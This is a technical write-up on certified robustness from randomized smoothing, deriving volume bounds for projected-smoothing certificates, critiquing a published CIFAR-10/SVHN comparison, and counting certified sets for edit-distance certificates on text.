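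The classifier depends on x only through Uᵀx, and a perturbation δ shifts this list by Uᵀδ. If the standard certificate gives radius R in the p-dimensional space, the prediction stays the same for every δ with

‖Uᵀδ‖ ≤ R.

Every perturbation is the sum of a part along the kept directions and a part along the discarded ones. The first part must have length at most R, but the second can be arbitrarily large because it has no effect on Uᵀδ. The certified region is therefore a p-dimensional ball extended infinitely along the d − p discarded directions. In three dimensions, it is an infinitely long round cylinder for p = 2 and a slab between two parallel planes for p = 1.

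Adding Gaussian noise to all d coordinates before the projection would produce the same smoothed classifier, because projecting this noise onto p perpendicular directions leaves p-dimensional Gaussian noise with the same σ. The theorem by Cohen and colleagues therefore already certifies a ball of radius R around x. The cylinder contains this ball and has the same worst-case radius. The additional volume comes from knowing which directions the base classifier discards.

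That fact also matters in attacks. Pfrommer and colleagues attacked both kinds of smoothed classifier on 500 CIFAR-10 images, changing them only along low-variance directions. When they raised the permitted change per colour value from 8 to 32 brightness levels, the accuracy of ordinary smoothing fell from 76% to 59%, while that of projected smoothing stayed at 79%.

### Why the exact volume is out of reach

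The cylinder's volume is infinite, but most of it consists of inputs that no attacker can use. *Improving l1-Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing by Leveraging Box Constraints* (Voracek and Hein, 2023) points out that a system can easily detect any input outside the feasible range. Pfrommer and colleagues therefore measure only the part of the cylinder inside the input cube. They centre the cube at zero, so every coordinate runs from −½ to ½ and the centre is a uniformly mid-grey image.

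Principal components mix many pixels, so the cylinder lies at an angle to the cube. If the projection instead kept p of the original coordinates, the problem would split in two, with the kept coordinates confined to a p-dimensional ball and the others free to take any feasible value. Rotation makes a similar difference for boxes. According to *Approximating the volume of unions and intersections of high-dimensional geometric objects* (2008), the volume of an intersection of boxes is easy to compute if every box is parallel to the axes, but #P-hard if the boxes can point in any direction. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any puzzle whose solutions are quick to check, and nobody has an efficient method for such problems.

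Computing the volume is hard even when p = 1, where the region is a slab. If one of the slab's two faces lies outside the cube, only the other cuts the cube. *Deterministic Volume Estimation of Truncated Hypercubes* (Gunluk, 2026) cites a proof by Dyer and Frieze that computing the volume of a cube cut by a single flat face is #P-hard. *Slices, slabs, and sections of the unit hypercube* gives exact formulas for slabs, but the standard inclusion–exclusion formula can have as many as 2^d terms, one for each corner of the cube.

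Approximating the volume is easier than computing it exactly, but still difficult. Drawing random points from the cube and counting those in the region fails when the region fills only 10^−1000 of the cube, because in practice no sample will land in it. Randomized algorithms that work through a sequence of distributions avoid this problem and take polynomial time. Deterministic algorithms that can only test whether a point belongs to a convex region need exponential time, even for a rough approximation.

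Gunluk gives a polynomial-time deterministic algorithm for regions with an explicit description, but only if each constraint is a sum of nondecreasing convex functions, each of a single coordinate. The algorithm covers, for example, a norm ball centred at a corner of the cube. The cylinder does not qualify because ‖Uᵀδ‖² contains products of different coordinates.

### Vaaler's theorem

The lower bound relies on Vaaler's 1979 theorem that every k-dimensional slice through the centre of the unit cube has k-dimensional volume at least 1. A k-dimensional slice is the part of the cube that lies in a k-dimensional flat subspace. In a unit square, for example, a line through the centre has length at least 1 inside the square, and √2 if it runs along a diagonal.

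*Extremal sections and projections of certain convex bodies* (Nayar and Tkocz, 2022) traces the theorem to a conjecture by Good, who wanted to know when a system of linear inequalities has a nonzero integer solution. It also notes that the volume equals 1 only if k of the coordinate axes span the slice, and is larger for every other slice.

A short proof comes from an argument that Rogers published in 1958 for a problem about packing spheres. Karasev (2025), in *Rogers's proof of Vaaler's theorem*, applies it to the cube from −1 to 1, where the claim is that a central slice has volume at least 2^k:

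1. On a face of this cube where m coordinates equal 1 or −1, every point is at least √m from the centre. A face of the slice that has m fewer dimensions than the slice lies in such a face of the cube, so it is at least as far away.
2. Divide the slice into simplices, which generalize triangles. Each simplex has one corner at the centre and its other corners at the points nearest the centre on a sequence of ever smaller faces.
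3. Map each simplex onto a simplex from the same kind of division of a k-dimensional cube. There, the corners lie at distances of exactly 0, 1, √2 and so on up to √k. This map never moves a point further from the centre.
4. The unit ball around the centre therefore fills no larger a share of each simplex in the slice than it fills of the k-dimensional cube.
5. The slice contains the whole k-dimensional unit ball. Adding up the simplices shows that the slice has at least the volume of the k-dimensional cube, which is 2^k.

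Halving all lengths gives Vaaler's bound of 1 for the unit cube.

### From a slice to the cylinder

To apply the theorem, Pfrommer and colleagues build a set that fits inside both the cylinder and the input cube and has a volume they can bound.

**Scaling.** A cube of side s is a scaled copy of the unit cube, so its central k-dimensional slices have volume at least s^k.

**Moving off the centre.** The inputs with the same projection as x form a flat slice through x with d − p dimensions, which usually misses the centre of the cube. Let t be the smallest ℓ∞ norm of any point on this flat, and let x* be a point with that norm. In image terms, x* is the image closest to uniform mid-grey among those with the same projection as x, and t is its largest deviation from mid-grey. Every coordinate of x* is at most t in absolute value. A cube of side s − 2t centred at x* therefore fits inside the cube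 of side s centred at zero. Since the flat passes through the centre of the smaller cube, Vaaler's theorem gives its slice a volume of at least

(s − 2t)^(d−p).

Let s = 1 − 2R, so that every point of the slice has coordinates of at most ½ − R in absolute value. A perturbation of length at most R along the kept directions changes no coordinate by more than R, so adding it to a point of the slice keeps the point inside the input cube.

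**Multiplying.** All the sums of such a perturbation and such a point form a set that lies inside both the cylinder and the cube. The ball and the slice lie in perpendicular directions, so the volume of this set is the product of theirs. Write V_p(1) for the volume of the unit ℓ2 ball in p dimensions. The certified volume inside the cube is then at least

V_p(1) · R^p · (1 − 2R − 2t)^(d−p).

The formula requires R ≤ ½ − t. For a larger R, the cube of side 1 − 2R no longer contains x*, and the base of the last power becomes negative. If the certified radius is larger than ½ − t, the bound still applies with a smaller R, because a certificate for one radius also covers every smaller radius.

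For example, let d = 2 and p = 1, and suppose the projection keeps the first coordinate. If x = (0.2, 0.1) and R = 0.1, the certified region is the strip where the first coordinate lies between 0.1 and 0.3. The part inside the square has width 0.2 and height 1, so its true area is 0.2.

The points with the same projection as x form the vertical line through 0.2. The point on it with the smallest ℓ∞ norm can be (0.2, 0), which gives t = 0.2. A one-dimensional unit ball is an interval of length 2, so the bound is

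2 × 0.1 × (1 − 0.2 − 0.4) = 0.08.

The bound has the correct width but a height of 0.4 instead of 1. Moving off the centre reduces the height by 0.4, and leaving room for the ball reduces it by another 0.2. Applying Vaaler's theorem does not loosen the bound here because the line is parallel to an axis.

### Finding t with a linear program

Finding t means minimizing the largest absolute value among d coordinates. With v₁, …, v_{d−p} as perpendicular unit vectors along the discarded directions, every point on the flat has the form

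x + α₁v₁ + … + α_{d−p}v_{d−p}.

A standard reformulation as a linear program adds one variable τ, requires every coordinate of this point to lie between −τ and τ, and minimizes τ. On CIFAR-10 with p = 450, the program has 2,623 variables and 6,144 inequalities. Pfrommer and colleagues report that solving takes about 16 seconds per input on average for CIFAR-10 and 19 seconds for SVHN, comparable to their sampling time.

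For inputs as large as ImageNet photographs, the program did not fit in the machine's 56 gibibytes of memory. With 450 kept components, the vectors v_i would have 22.6 billion entries, or about 181 gigabytes at eight bytes each.

The limit comes from this formulation of the problem. The same flat is the set of points y with Uᵀy = Uᵀx, so one can minimize the largest absolute coordinate of y directly. That version needs only the matrix U, which would take about 0.54 gigabytes. The solver also doesn't need to reach the optimum, because any y on the flat with all its coordinates strictly between −½ and ½ can replace x* in the proof, with its own ℓ∞ norm in place of t. The bound is then smaller but still valid.

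To check whether an attack's perturbation δ lies inside the certified region, one computes ‖Uᵀδ‖ and compares it with R. This does not require the linear program, which serves only to measure the volume.

### Why a smaller radius gives a better bound

Increasing R never reduces the certified volume, but it can lower the bound. A larger ball needs more room at the faces of the cube, which shortens the slice. In the two-dimensional example, raising R from 0.1 to 0.25 increases the strip's true area from 0.2 to 0.5 but lowers the bound from 0.08 to 2 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.05.

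Since every smaller radius is also certified, one can insert any r up to R into the formula. The part that depends on r is r^p(1 − 2r − 2t)^(d−p). Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives

p/r = 2(d − p)/(1 − 2r − 2t),

and solving for r gives p(1 − 2t)/(2d). Below this value the bound rises with r, and above it the bound falls. The best choice is therefore

r* = min{R, p(1 − 2t)/(2d)}.

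This radius always satisfies r ≤ ½ − t. In the example, p(1 − 2t)/(2d) = 0.15, so the original radius of 0.1 stays the same. The radius of 0.25 shrinks to 0.15, which raises the bound from 0.05 to 0.09.

The adjustment matters much more in high dimensions. Pfrommer and colleagues use t = 0.4 as a typical value for natural images. With d = 3,072 and p = 450, the best radius is then 0.0146. Shrinking the radius of a certificate from R = 0.05 to this value raises the bound by 369 orders of magnitude. A certificate with R = 0.5 does not meet the condition R ≤ ½ − t = 0.1 until its radius is shrunk.

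Once R exceeds the best value, it no longer appears in the bound, which becomes

V_p(1) · (p/(2d))^p · (1 − p/d)^(d−p) · (1 − 2t)^d.

This expression depends only on d, p and t. With σ = 0.25 and the values above, every input with p_A above about 0.523 receives the same bound. A classifier that returns the winning class for slightly more than half of the noisy copies can therefore get the same bound as one that returns it for almost all of them, although the second has a larger true certified volume. Because better training can enlarge the certified regions without changing the bound, comparisons between projected classifiers should also report R.

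The bound is also very sensitive to t because of the power d. For the same d and p, it gives a log-volume of about −1,012 at t = 0 and −3,160 at t = 0.4, which is close to the median that Pfrommer and colleagues report for CIFAR-10. Raising t from 0.40 to 0.41 lowers the log-volume by another 141. Stopping the linear program early is therefore safe but can lower the bound by many orders of magnitude.

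### How much volume the proof gives away

All the inequalities in the proof can lose volume, though the possible losses differ greatly in size.

Nayar and Tkocz cite an upper bound by Keith Ball, which implies that a central slice with d − p dimensions has volume at most 2^(p/2). For p = 450, replacing the slice's volume by 1, the lower bound from Vaaler's theorem, therefore loses at most about 68 orders of magnitude.

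Moving the slice off the centre can loosen the bound much more. The bound treats the slice as if it shrank in every direction as t grows, which is wrong for a slice parallel to the axes. In the two-dimensional example, the vertical line has length 1 inside the square wherever it crosses, but this step alone lowers the bound on its length to 0.6. For a line that cuts off a corner at 45 degrees, the true length is √2(1 − 2t), so the factor 1 − 2t is necessary. A better bound would need more information about the direction of the slice than t provides. *On the volume of non-central sections of a cube* (2019) studies lower bounds for off-centre slices directly, using Vaaler's theorem among other tools.

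The bound also loses volume because the proof leaves a margin of R for the ball at every face of the cube, even though a perturbation of length R cannot change every coordinate by R at once. The radius adjustment reduces this loss but discards the outer part of the cylinder.

The bound can be zero even when the true volume is positive. Suppose x is the corner (½, ½) of the square and the projection keeps only the component along the diagonal through x. The points with the same projection as x form a line that touches the square only at this corner, so t = ½ and the bound is zero. But with R = 0.1, the certified part of the square is a triangle with area 0.01.

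Ball's theorem also gives an upper bound on the cylinder's volume inside the cube. Slices away from the centre are never larger than the parallel slice through the centre, so the volume is at most V_p(1) · R^p · 2^(p/2). For d = 3,072, p = 450, t = 0.4 and R = 0.5, the upper bound on the log-volume is −389 and the adjusted lower bound is −3,160, which leaves a wide range for the true value.

If the lower bound for a cylinder exceeds the exact volume of a ball, the cylinder has more volume. If the bound is smaller, either region could have more volume. We can use bounds to rank two projected classifiers only if the lower bound for one exceeds an upper bound for the other.

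### What the cube removes from an ordinary ball

The input cube also cuts regions with finite volume. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) argues that an attacker restricted to an ℓ1 ball can use only the part of the ball inside the image range. It also argues that evaluations overestimated the robustness of earlier networks because they used attacks designed without accounting for the image range. The closed-form volume formulas therefore overstate how many feasible inputs a certificate covers.

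The overstatement has a simple lower bound if reversing the sign of any single coordinate of a perturbation never takes it out of the region. This is true of balls in all three norms and of axis-aligned ellipsoids, boxes and generalized cross-polytopes. If one colour value of x is already 0 or 255, it can change in only one direction, which removes exactly half of the region. If k values are at these limits, at most 1/2^k of the region remains, because the other coordinates may remove more. For an image with 500 such values, the volume therefore falls by a factor of at least 2^500, or about 150 orders of magnitude. On CIFAR-10, a reduction by 2^500 lowers the equivalent radius by about 11%.

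Colour values near the boundary also matter, but only if they are within a few brightness levels of it. In an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10, a single colour value typically changes by about 2.3 levels. Taken alone, a value one level from the boundary removes about a third of the ball, while a value five levels away removes about 1.5%.

The average loss of volume depends strongly on the data set. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) reports logarithms of the volumes of ℓ∞ balls after the image range has cut them. The uncut values match base-2 logarithms for half-sides of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the cut lowers the logarithm from −12,270 to −12,354, so the volume shrinks by a factor of 2^84, or about 25 orders of magnitude. On MNIST, the logarithm falls from −577 to −1,297, or about 217 orders of magnitude, which is close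 to the maximum of 236 for an image with only pure black and white pixels.

The same paper tested whether attackers benefit from the infeasible volume. Allowing a gradient-based attack to leave the image range gave it access to a much larger volume but did not make it more effective, even on black-and-white MNIST images and highly saturated CIFAR-10 images. In some cases, the attack became slightly less effective.

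Cutting a region to the image range can change its shape a lot but remove little volume. Croce and Hein find that the image range changes the ℓ1 ball most, because they use a radius of 12, while no colour value can change by more than 1. But on CIFAR-10, the ball's long spikes contain almost none of its volume. For a uniformly mid-grey image, cutting them off removes less than 10^−50 of the volume.

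If two regions with this symmetry surround the same image, saturated values reduce both volumes by the same factor, so comparing the uncut volumes usually causes little distortion. Comparing a cylinder inside the cube with an uncut ball favors the ball, because the ball's volume still includes inputs outside the cube.

The factor 2^k does not apply to RANCER's rotated ellipsoids. With two values at the boundary, a long ellipse that points into the cube keeps almost half of its area rather than a quarter, while one that points across the corner keeps much less than a quarter. Computing the exact volume would again require intersecting a cube with a rotated region.

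Using the cube in the proof can also strengthen a certificate. Voracek and Hein derived new ℓ1 certificates from the fact that every adversarial input must lie in the image range. These certificates significantly improved certified ℓ1 robustness with the same classifiers and noise.

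## Reading the published comparison on CIFAR-10 and SVHN

Pfrommer and colleagues used their lower bound to compare projected smoothing with four other methods. Projected smoothing had the largest median volume on both data sets, by hundreds of orders of magnitude on CIFAR-10 and thousands on SVHN. Its first place is well supported, but several of the published volumes depend more on the settings and formulas than on how robust the classifiers are.

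### The five methods and their settings

| Method | Certified region | Noise and settings |
|---|---|---|
| Projected smoothing | Cylinder inside the input cube | Gaussian; 450 components on CIFAR-10, 150 on SVHN |
| Standard smoothing | ℓ2 ball | Gaussian |
| ANCER | Ellipsoid | Gaussian, fitted to each image |
| ℓ1 smoothing | ℓ1 ball | Uniform, σ = 0.25 |
| ℓ∞ smoothing | ℓ∞ ball | Gaussian, σ = 0.15 |

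For uniform noise, σ is again the standard deviation, so each coordinate's noise ranges from −√3σ to √3σ. The list of chosen settings omits the noise levels for standard and projected smoothing.

The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ baselines use the kinds of noise that Yang and colleagues found to work best. They proved that each norm has an ideal noise shape for inputs that the smoothed classifier barely gets right. For ℓ1 this shape is a cube, which is the shape of uniform noise. For ℓ∞ it is a polytope too complicated to sample from, but a ball approximates it well in high dimensions. In their experiments, ball-shaped noise gave better ℓ∞ certificates than cube-shaped noise.

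All the networks are Wide ResNets, a common type of image classifier, trained with the code of Yang and colleagues. The fine-tuning for projected smoothing took another 20 epochs. Pfrommer and colleagues chose the settings by trying several values on test images, with 10,000 noise samples per image. For the final results, they certified 500 test images with a million samples per image, ten times the usual number. The extra samples raise the largest possible Gaussian radius from about 3.8σ to 4.35σ.

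In the published comparison, ANCER ran without its memory, and each ellipsoid was recorded as if the noise fitted to that image applied to every input. The paper acknowledges that these certificates are invalid for the system in use, but includes them because they give ANCER an advantage. If projected smoothing still certifies more volume, the missing memory cannot explain the result.

The paper goes too far in calling ANCER's volumes an upper bound for any method that fits an ellipsoid to each input. ANCER runs a gradient search on one trained network, and a different search or network could yield larger ellipsoids.

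### The results as volumes and as lengths

The log-volumes below are medians over the images that each method classified correctly. The equivalent radii are derived from them.

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 log-volume | CIFAR-10 equivalent radius | SVHN accuracy | SVHN log-volume | SVHN equivalent radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected smoothing | 85.8% | −3,175 | 1.24 | 91.4% | −1,578 | 4.12 |
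| Standard smoothing | 87.8% | −4,377 | 0.51 | 92.6% | −4,280 | 0.54 |
| ANCER | 87.4% | −3,881 | 0.73 | 91.2% | −4,031 | 0.65 |
| ℓ1 smoothing | 83.8% | −9,573 | 0.010 | 93.0% | −9,573 | 0.010 |
| ℓ∞ smoothing | 85.4% | −6,102 | 0.14 | 92.6% | −6,171 | 0.13 |

Projected smoothing certifies a volume 706 orders of magnitude larger than ANCER's on CIFAR-10 and 2,453 orders larger on SVHN. Its equivalent radius is 1.7 times ANCER's on CIFAR-10 and 6.3 times ANCER's on SVHN. Compared with standard smoothing, its equivalent radius is 2.5 times as large on CIFAR-10 and 7.6 times as large on SVHN.

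The median is a sensible summary here because a mean of the raw volumes would depend almost entirely on the few images with the largest regions. But the median doesn't show the rest of the distribution. Pfrommer and colleagues note that ANCER has higher certified accuracy at small volumes, while projected smoothing does better at large ones.

The accuracies are too close to rank the methods. With 500 test images, the gap of two percentage points between projected and standard smoothing on CIFAR-10 is ten images, and the gap between the best and second-best accuracies on SVHN is two images.

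The much larger volume does not come with a larger worst-case radius. On CIFAR-10, Pfrommer and colleagues found that the radii certified after projection were very similar to those of standard smoothing. They correctly conclude that the additional volume comes from the discarded directions.

### What determines the projection's volume

As the formula for the bound implies, the published volume hardly depends on the certified radius. At the paper's typical t = 0.4 and p = 450, every certificate with a radius above 0.0146 has the same log-volume, about −3,160, and the reported median is −3,175.

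Since nearly all the certified radii on CIFAR-10 should be well above 0.0146, the bound for each image depends only on d, p and t. Taking its logarithm splits it into a part that p fixes for the whole data set and a part that t fixes for each image. If the same holds on SVHN, the medians split as follows:

| | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Kept components p | 450 | 150 |
| Part fixed by p | −1,012 | −377 |
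| Part fixed by t | −2,163 | −1,201 |
| Median log-volume | −3,175 | −1,578 |
| Value of t at the median | 0.401 | 0.297 |

The implied t on CIFAR-10 almost exactly matches the paper's typical value, which supports this reading. The classifier affects the median only through the set of images it labels correctly.

A much less robust classifier could therefore have produced the same result. If projected smoothing had certified a radius of only 0.0146 along the kept directions, which allows a single colour value to change by at most 3.7 brightness levels, its median volume would still have been about −3,175. A certified radius of 0.00015 would have been enough to tie with ANCER's median.

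Pfrommer and colleagues attribute the much larger lead on SVHN to the data set being easier to compress. In the table, the bound is 1,597 orders of magnitude higher on SVHN than on CIFAR-10. Of these, 635 come directly from keeping fewer components and 962 from the smaller t. Some of the 962 may also be due to the smaller p, because discarding more directions leaves more freedom to move an image towards mid-grey.

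### Varying the number of kept components

Pfrommer and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with a range of values for p. Accuracy at small volumes was similar for every p of 300 or more, and certified volume grew as p fell. If p is very small, the reconstructed images lose too much detail to classify. They recommend keeping enough components to explain 95% to 99% of the variance, and say the exact choice matters little.

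The formula alone predicts most of the growth in volume. With t fixed at 0.4, it gives:

| Kept components | Log-volume of the bound | Equivalent radius |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | −2,853 | 1.58 |
| 450 | −3,160 | 1.26 |
| 620 | −3,490 | 0.98 |

Keeping more principal components cannot lower t, so the real differences should be at least this large. All of them can occur without any change in the certified radius.

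At t = 0.4, the bound stays above ANCER's median up to about 830 components and above standard smoothing's up to about 1,120. This agrees with the paper's finding that projected smoothing leads over a wide range of p. But it also means that discarding a few hundred more directions can raise the bound by hundreds of orders of magnitude, if accuracy holds up.

The same effect makes the test with random directions harder to interpret, because Pfrommer and colleagues kept 1,500 components there instead of 450. At t = 0.4, the formula gives about −4,983 for p = 1,500, which is below the median for standard smoothing. The larger p alone could therefore explain the weaker certificates in that test, though t may also differ between random directions and principal components.

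### Why the ℓ1 volume is the same on both data sets

ℓ1 smoothing has a median log-volume of −9,573 on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Two sets of images as different as these would hardly produce the same value unless something limited it.

Uniform noise between −λ and λ limits the certified ℓ1 radius to at most λ. At σ = 0.25, λ is √3 × 0.25 ≈ 0.433, and an ℓ1 ball of this radius has a log-volume of −9,573. An image needs a lower bound on p_A of at least 0.9999 to reach this value after rounding. At least half of the correctly classified images on each data set must have reached this log-volume, so the median cannot show which classifier was more robust.

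More noise would raise the limit, and σ = 0.25 is near the low end of the range in use. The code library by Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) offers CIFAR-10 networks trained with uniform noise from σ = 0.15 to σ = 3.5. Yang and colleagues certified 28% of CIFAR-10 test images at an ℓ1 radius of 4 using stability training, which penalizes a network for changing its output when noise is added. The noise level in the comparison by Pfrommer and colleagues kept every image below a radius of 0.5.

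Pfrommer and colleagues explain that more noise lowered accuracy substantially without bringing the volume close to that of the other methods. The volume formula supports this explanation, because an ℓ1 ball needs a radius of 21.3 to match the median volume of standard smoothing on CIFAR-10, which would require σ to be at least 12.3. Even at σ = 3.5, the highest possible log-volume is −6,052. More noise would have narrowed the gap by thousands of orders of magnitude, but ℓ1 smoothing would still have had a smaller certified volume than standard smoothing.

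At these settings, comparing the certified regions by containment gives the same ranking as comparing them by volume. An ℓ1 ball of radius 0.433 lies inside an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.51, so for an image with these two certificates, standard smoothing certifies every perturbation that ℓ1 smoothing certifies.

### The cube inside the ball

The ℓ∞ baseline uses Gaussian noise, so its certificate is the largest cube inside a certified ℓ2 ball. For images of this size, reporting the cube instead of the ball lowers the reported volume by about 966 orders of magnitude, even though the classifier and its guarantee are the same.

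On SVHN, standard smoothing and ℓ∞ smoothing have the same accuracy, 92.6%, which suggests that both rows describe the same classifier. If so, their volumes should differ by 966 orders of magnitude, but the published volumes differ by 1,891.

The remaining 925 orders of magnitude correspond to a factor of 2^3072. A cube with half-side r has volume (2r)^d, and leaving out the 2 produces exactly this error. Subtracting 966 for the cube and 925 for the missing factor from −4,280 gives −6,171, the published value. The calculation probably used the ℓ∞ radius as the cube's full side. Otherwise, the ℓ∞ baseline's median radius would have to be half that of standard smoothing by coincidence.

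The CIFAR-10 results also suggest that a factor is missing. As published, −6,102 implies a cube inscribed in an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.29. The ℓ∞ baseline would then have both lower accuracy and a much smaller radius than standard smoothing, although both use Gaussian noise. With the missing factor restored, the ball's radius is 0.57, slightly more than the 0.51 of standard smoothing. A classifier with more noise is expected to have lower accuracy and a larger radius.

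| ℓ∞ baseline | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Published log-volume | −6,102 | −6,171 |
| Cube, with the factor restored | −5,177 | −5,246 |
| ℓ2 ball that the same noise certifies | −4,211 | −4,280 |

Restoring the factor does not change the order of the five methods. But measuring the ball instead of the cube puts the ℓ∞ baseline 166 orders of magnitude above standard smoothing on CIFAR-10. The baseline ranks low in the published table because of the choice of norm, and probably also an arithmetic error, rather than because its classifier is weaker.

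### How far the lead can be trusted

The comparison is biased against projected smoothing in two ways. The volume reported for projected smoothing is a lower bound, while the volumes of the balls and ellipsoids come from exact formulas. The baseline volumes also include the parts of these regions that lie outside the input cube. Projected smoothing therefore certifies more volume than the baselines at these settings, and 706 and 2,453 are lower bounds on the true difference, which could be much larger.

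The noise level matters more. On CIFAR-10, a ball of radius 1.25 has a log-volume of −3,168, slightly above the projection's median. In the best earlier isotropic results that Hong and colleagues collected, 41% of CIFAR-10 test images had a certified radius of at least 1.25, so the certified balls for these images can have more volume than the projection's median bound.

Those balls require a noise level of at least 0.33, and accuracy usually falls as noise increases. Pfrommer and colleagues compare classifiers with accuracies of 84% to 88%, where projected smoothing has a clear advantage. But increasing the noise enlarges a ball's volume, while it affects the projection's bound only by changing which images the classifier gets right. Comparing the methods at a higher noise level would therefore shrink the published lead, even if the cylinders grew too. On SVHN, a ball would need a radius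 of about 4.1 to match projected smoothing, which requires a noise level above 0.9 even with a million samples.

### Whether the discarded directions matter

The gain lies in the discarded directions, so its practical value depends on whether an attacker can use them. Tests on an undefended network suggest that an attacker can. Attacks restricted to these directions succeeded about as often as unrestricted ones when allowed roughly four times the change per colour value.

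Two details make this result somewhat stronger. The network was trained with Gaussian noise (σ = 0.15), so it was not an especially fragile target. The restricted attack also took only 5 steps, while the unrestricted one took 40. Each restricted step required solving a quadratic program to keep the perturbation in the low-variance directions, within the permitted change and inside the image range. With more steps, the restricted attack might have needed less than four times the change. But the CIFAR-10 test covered only 100 images.

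Low-variance attacks were less effective on SVHN, the data set where projected smoothing gains the most volume, than on CIFAR-10. For SVHN, Pfrommer and colleagues let the attack use every direction beyond the components that explain 95% of the variance, compared with 99% for CIFAR-10.

When they attacked the two smoothed classifiers on CIFAR-10, Pfrommer and colleagues did not always confine the attack to low-variance directions. The columns below give the length they allowed along the high-variance directions. Each prediction used 100 noise samples, and each cell gives the accuracy of standard smoothing, then that of projected smoothing:

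| Largest change per colour value | Length 0 | Length 0.25 | Length 0.5 | Length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 levels | 76%, 79% | 65%, 69% | 54%, 58% | 34%, 35% |
| 16 levels | 71%, 79% | 60%, 69% | 50%, 58% | 28%, 35% |
| 32 levels | 59%, 79% | 50%, 69% | 39%, 58% | 20%, 35% |

At length 0, the attack cannot affect projected smoothing, so 79% is the method's accuracy without an effective attack. This is lower than the 85.8% in the main comparison. The classifier abstains more often with only 100 samples, which may explain some of the difference.

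Standard smoothing loses 14 to 17 points in every column when the number of levels rises from 8 to 32, while projected smoothing loses none. The worst-case radius would not show this benefit.

Both methods lose about 40 points when the perturbation length along the high-variance directions increases from 0 to 1. Perturbations along the discarded directions do less damage, even though they can be much longer, reaching a length of almost 7 at 32 levels per colour value. An attacker gains most from the directions that the projection keeps, but a larger certified radius along those directions would not change the published volume.

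## Counting certified inputs when the data are text or code

A text or a program is a sequence of *tokens*, such as words or bytes. A certified region around it is a set of separate sequences, so it has no volume, but its sequences can be counted. In *CERT-ED*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) call this number the *certified cardinality* and describe it as the discrete analogue of the volume that Pfrommer and colleagues used for images.

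### Counting substitutions

The *Hamming distance* between two sequences of equal length is the number of positions at which they differ. To reach distance i from a text of n tokens, an attacker picks i positions and puts one of the other k − 1 tokens in the vocabulary at each. The number of sequences within distance r is therefore exactly

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1)(k − 1) + … + C(n, r)(k − 1)^r,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i positions out of n. For 100 tokens, a vocabulary of 30,000 and radius 2, this gives

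1 + 100 × 29,999 + 4,950 × 29,999² ≈ 4.5 × 10¹².

Almost all of these sequences differ from the original in two places. Allowing one more substitution (radius 3) raises the count by about six orders of magnitude, to about 4.4 × 10¹⁸.

The count also grows with the length of the text and the size of the vocabulary. Doubling the length to 200 tokens multiplies it by 4 at radius 2 and by 69 at radius 6. Enlarging the vocabulary from 30,000 to 50,265 tokens multiplies it by 2.8 and 22 at the same two radii. A long text can therefore have a larger count than a short one with the same radius, even though the attacker is allowed to change a smaller share of its tokens.

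The vocabulary size is partly a convention. In the CERT-ED experiments, an edit changes a whole word, but the assumed vocabulary of 50,265 comes from RoBERTa, the language model behind the base classifier. RoBERTa's tokens are often parts of words. Any string without a space could be a word, and the certificate covers all such strings, so the true count has no upper limit. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the vocabulary size depends on what the attacker can do. Published counts are comparable only if they assume the same vocabulary.

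### Why insertions and deletions are harder to count

Inserting one word at the start of a text shifts every later word, so the Hamming distance no longer applies. The *edit distance*, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. Some authors use "Levenshtein distance" only for insertions and deletions. A substitution counts as one edit, so the edit-distance ball contains the Hamming ball of the same radius. The Hamming ball does not contain the edit-distance ball, because deleting the first token and adding a new one at the end takes two edits but can change every position.

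Counting the ways to edit a text overstates the size of the ball, because different edits can produce the same sequence. Deleting either word of "very very" leaves "very". Deleting one token from a text of 100 identical tokens can produce only one sequence, while deleting one from a 100-token text whose neighbouring tokens all differ can produce 100.

Insertions are easier to count. There are 101 places to insert a token into a text of 100 tokens, which gives 101 × 30,000 = 3,030,000 possible insertions. Inserting a copy of a token just before or just after it gives the same result, and counting each result once leaves 3,029,900 sequences. In general, r insertions produce

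C(n + r, 0) + C(n + r, 1)(k − 1) + … + C(n + r, r)(k − 1)^r

distinct sequences, whatever the original text. For two insertions in the example, this is about 4.6 × 10¹². All of these sequences have 102 tokens, so none of them is in the Hamming ball. Adding the two counts gives a lower bound of 9.1 × 10¹² on the size of the edit-distance ball.

That leaves the sequences with 101 tokens, most of which come from one insertion and one substitution. Their number depends on the text. If the text repeats a single token, there are about 4.5 × 10¹², because swapping the positions of the insertion and the substitution gives the same sequence. If no token repeats, there are about 9.0 × 10¹². The whole ball therefore has about 1.8 × 10¹³ sequences when no token repeats, compared with about 1.4 × 10¹³ when the text repeats a single token.

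Charalampopoulos, Pissis and colleagues (2020) proved in *Unary Words Have the Smallest Levenshtein k-Neighbourhoods* that a text of one repeated token has the smallest Levenshtein ball for its length. The size of that ball is therefore a lower bound for every text of the same length, and CERT-ED uses a bound from this paper. For long texts and large vocabularies, the bound is about r + 1 times the size of the Hamming ball.

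For a text without repetition, each of the r changes can be a substitution or an insertion, so the true factor is closer to 2^r. At radius 6, the two factors are 7 and 64, which fits Huang and colleagues' statement that their bound is typically about one order of magnitude too low. At radius 10, the gap would be nearly two orders of magnitude.

*Computable Bounds and Monte Carlo Estimates of the Expected Edit Distance* (2022) gives an upper bound on the number of sequences in the edit-distance ball that have the same length as the original. The bound counts lists of edits rather than the resulting sequences, so it can count a sequence more than once, but it exceeds the Hamming count in the example by only 2%. Nearly all the sequences that the edit-distance ball adds to the Hamming ball are therefore longer than the original.

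*On the Size of Balls and Anticodes of Small Diameter* (2022) notes that little is known about the size of balls defined by insertions and deletions when the length, radius and central sequence are arbitrary. For a particular text, however, the algorithm in *On the Levenshtein Automaton and the Size of the Neighborhood* can count the sequences exactly, in time that grows linearly with the length of the text. Huang and colleagues judged that exact counting required too much computation for the small improvement over their bound.

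### A certificate from random deletion

Because Gaussian noise makes no sense for words or bytes, *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) deletes each token independently with probability p and takes a vote over the base classifier's predictions on the shortened inputs.

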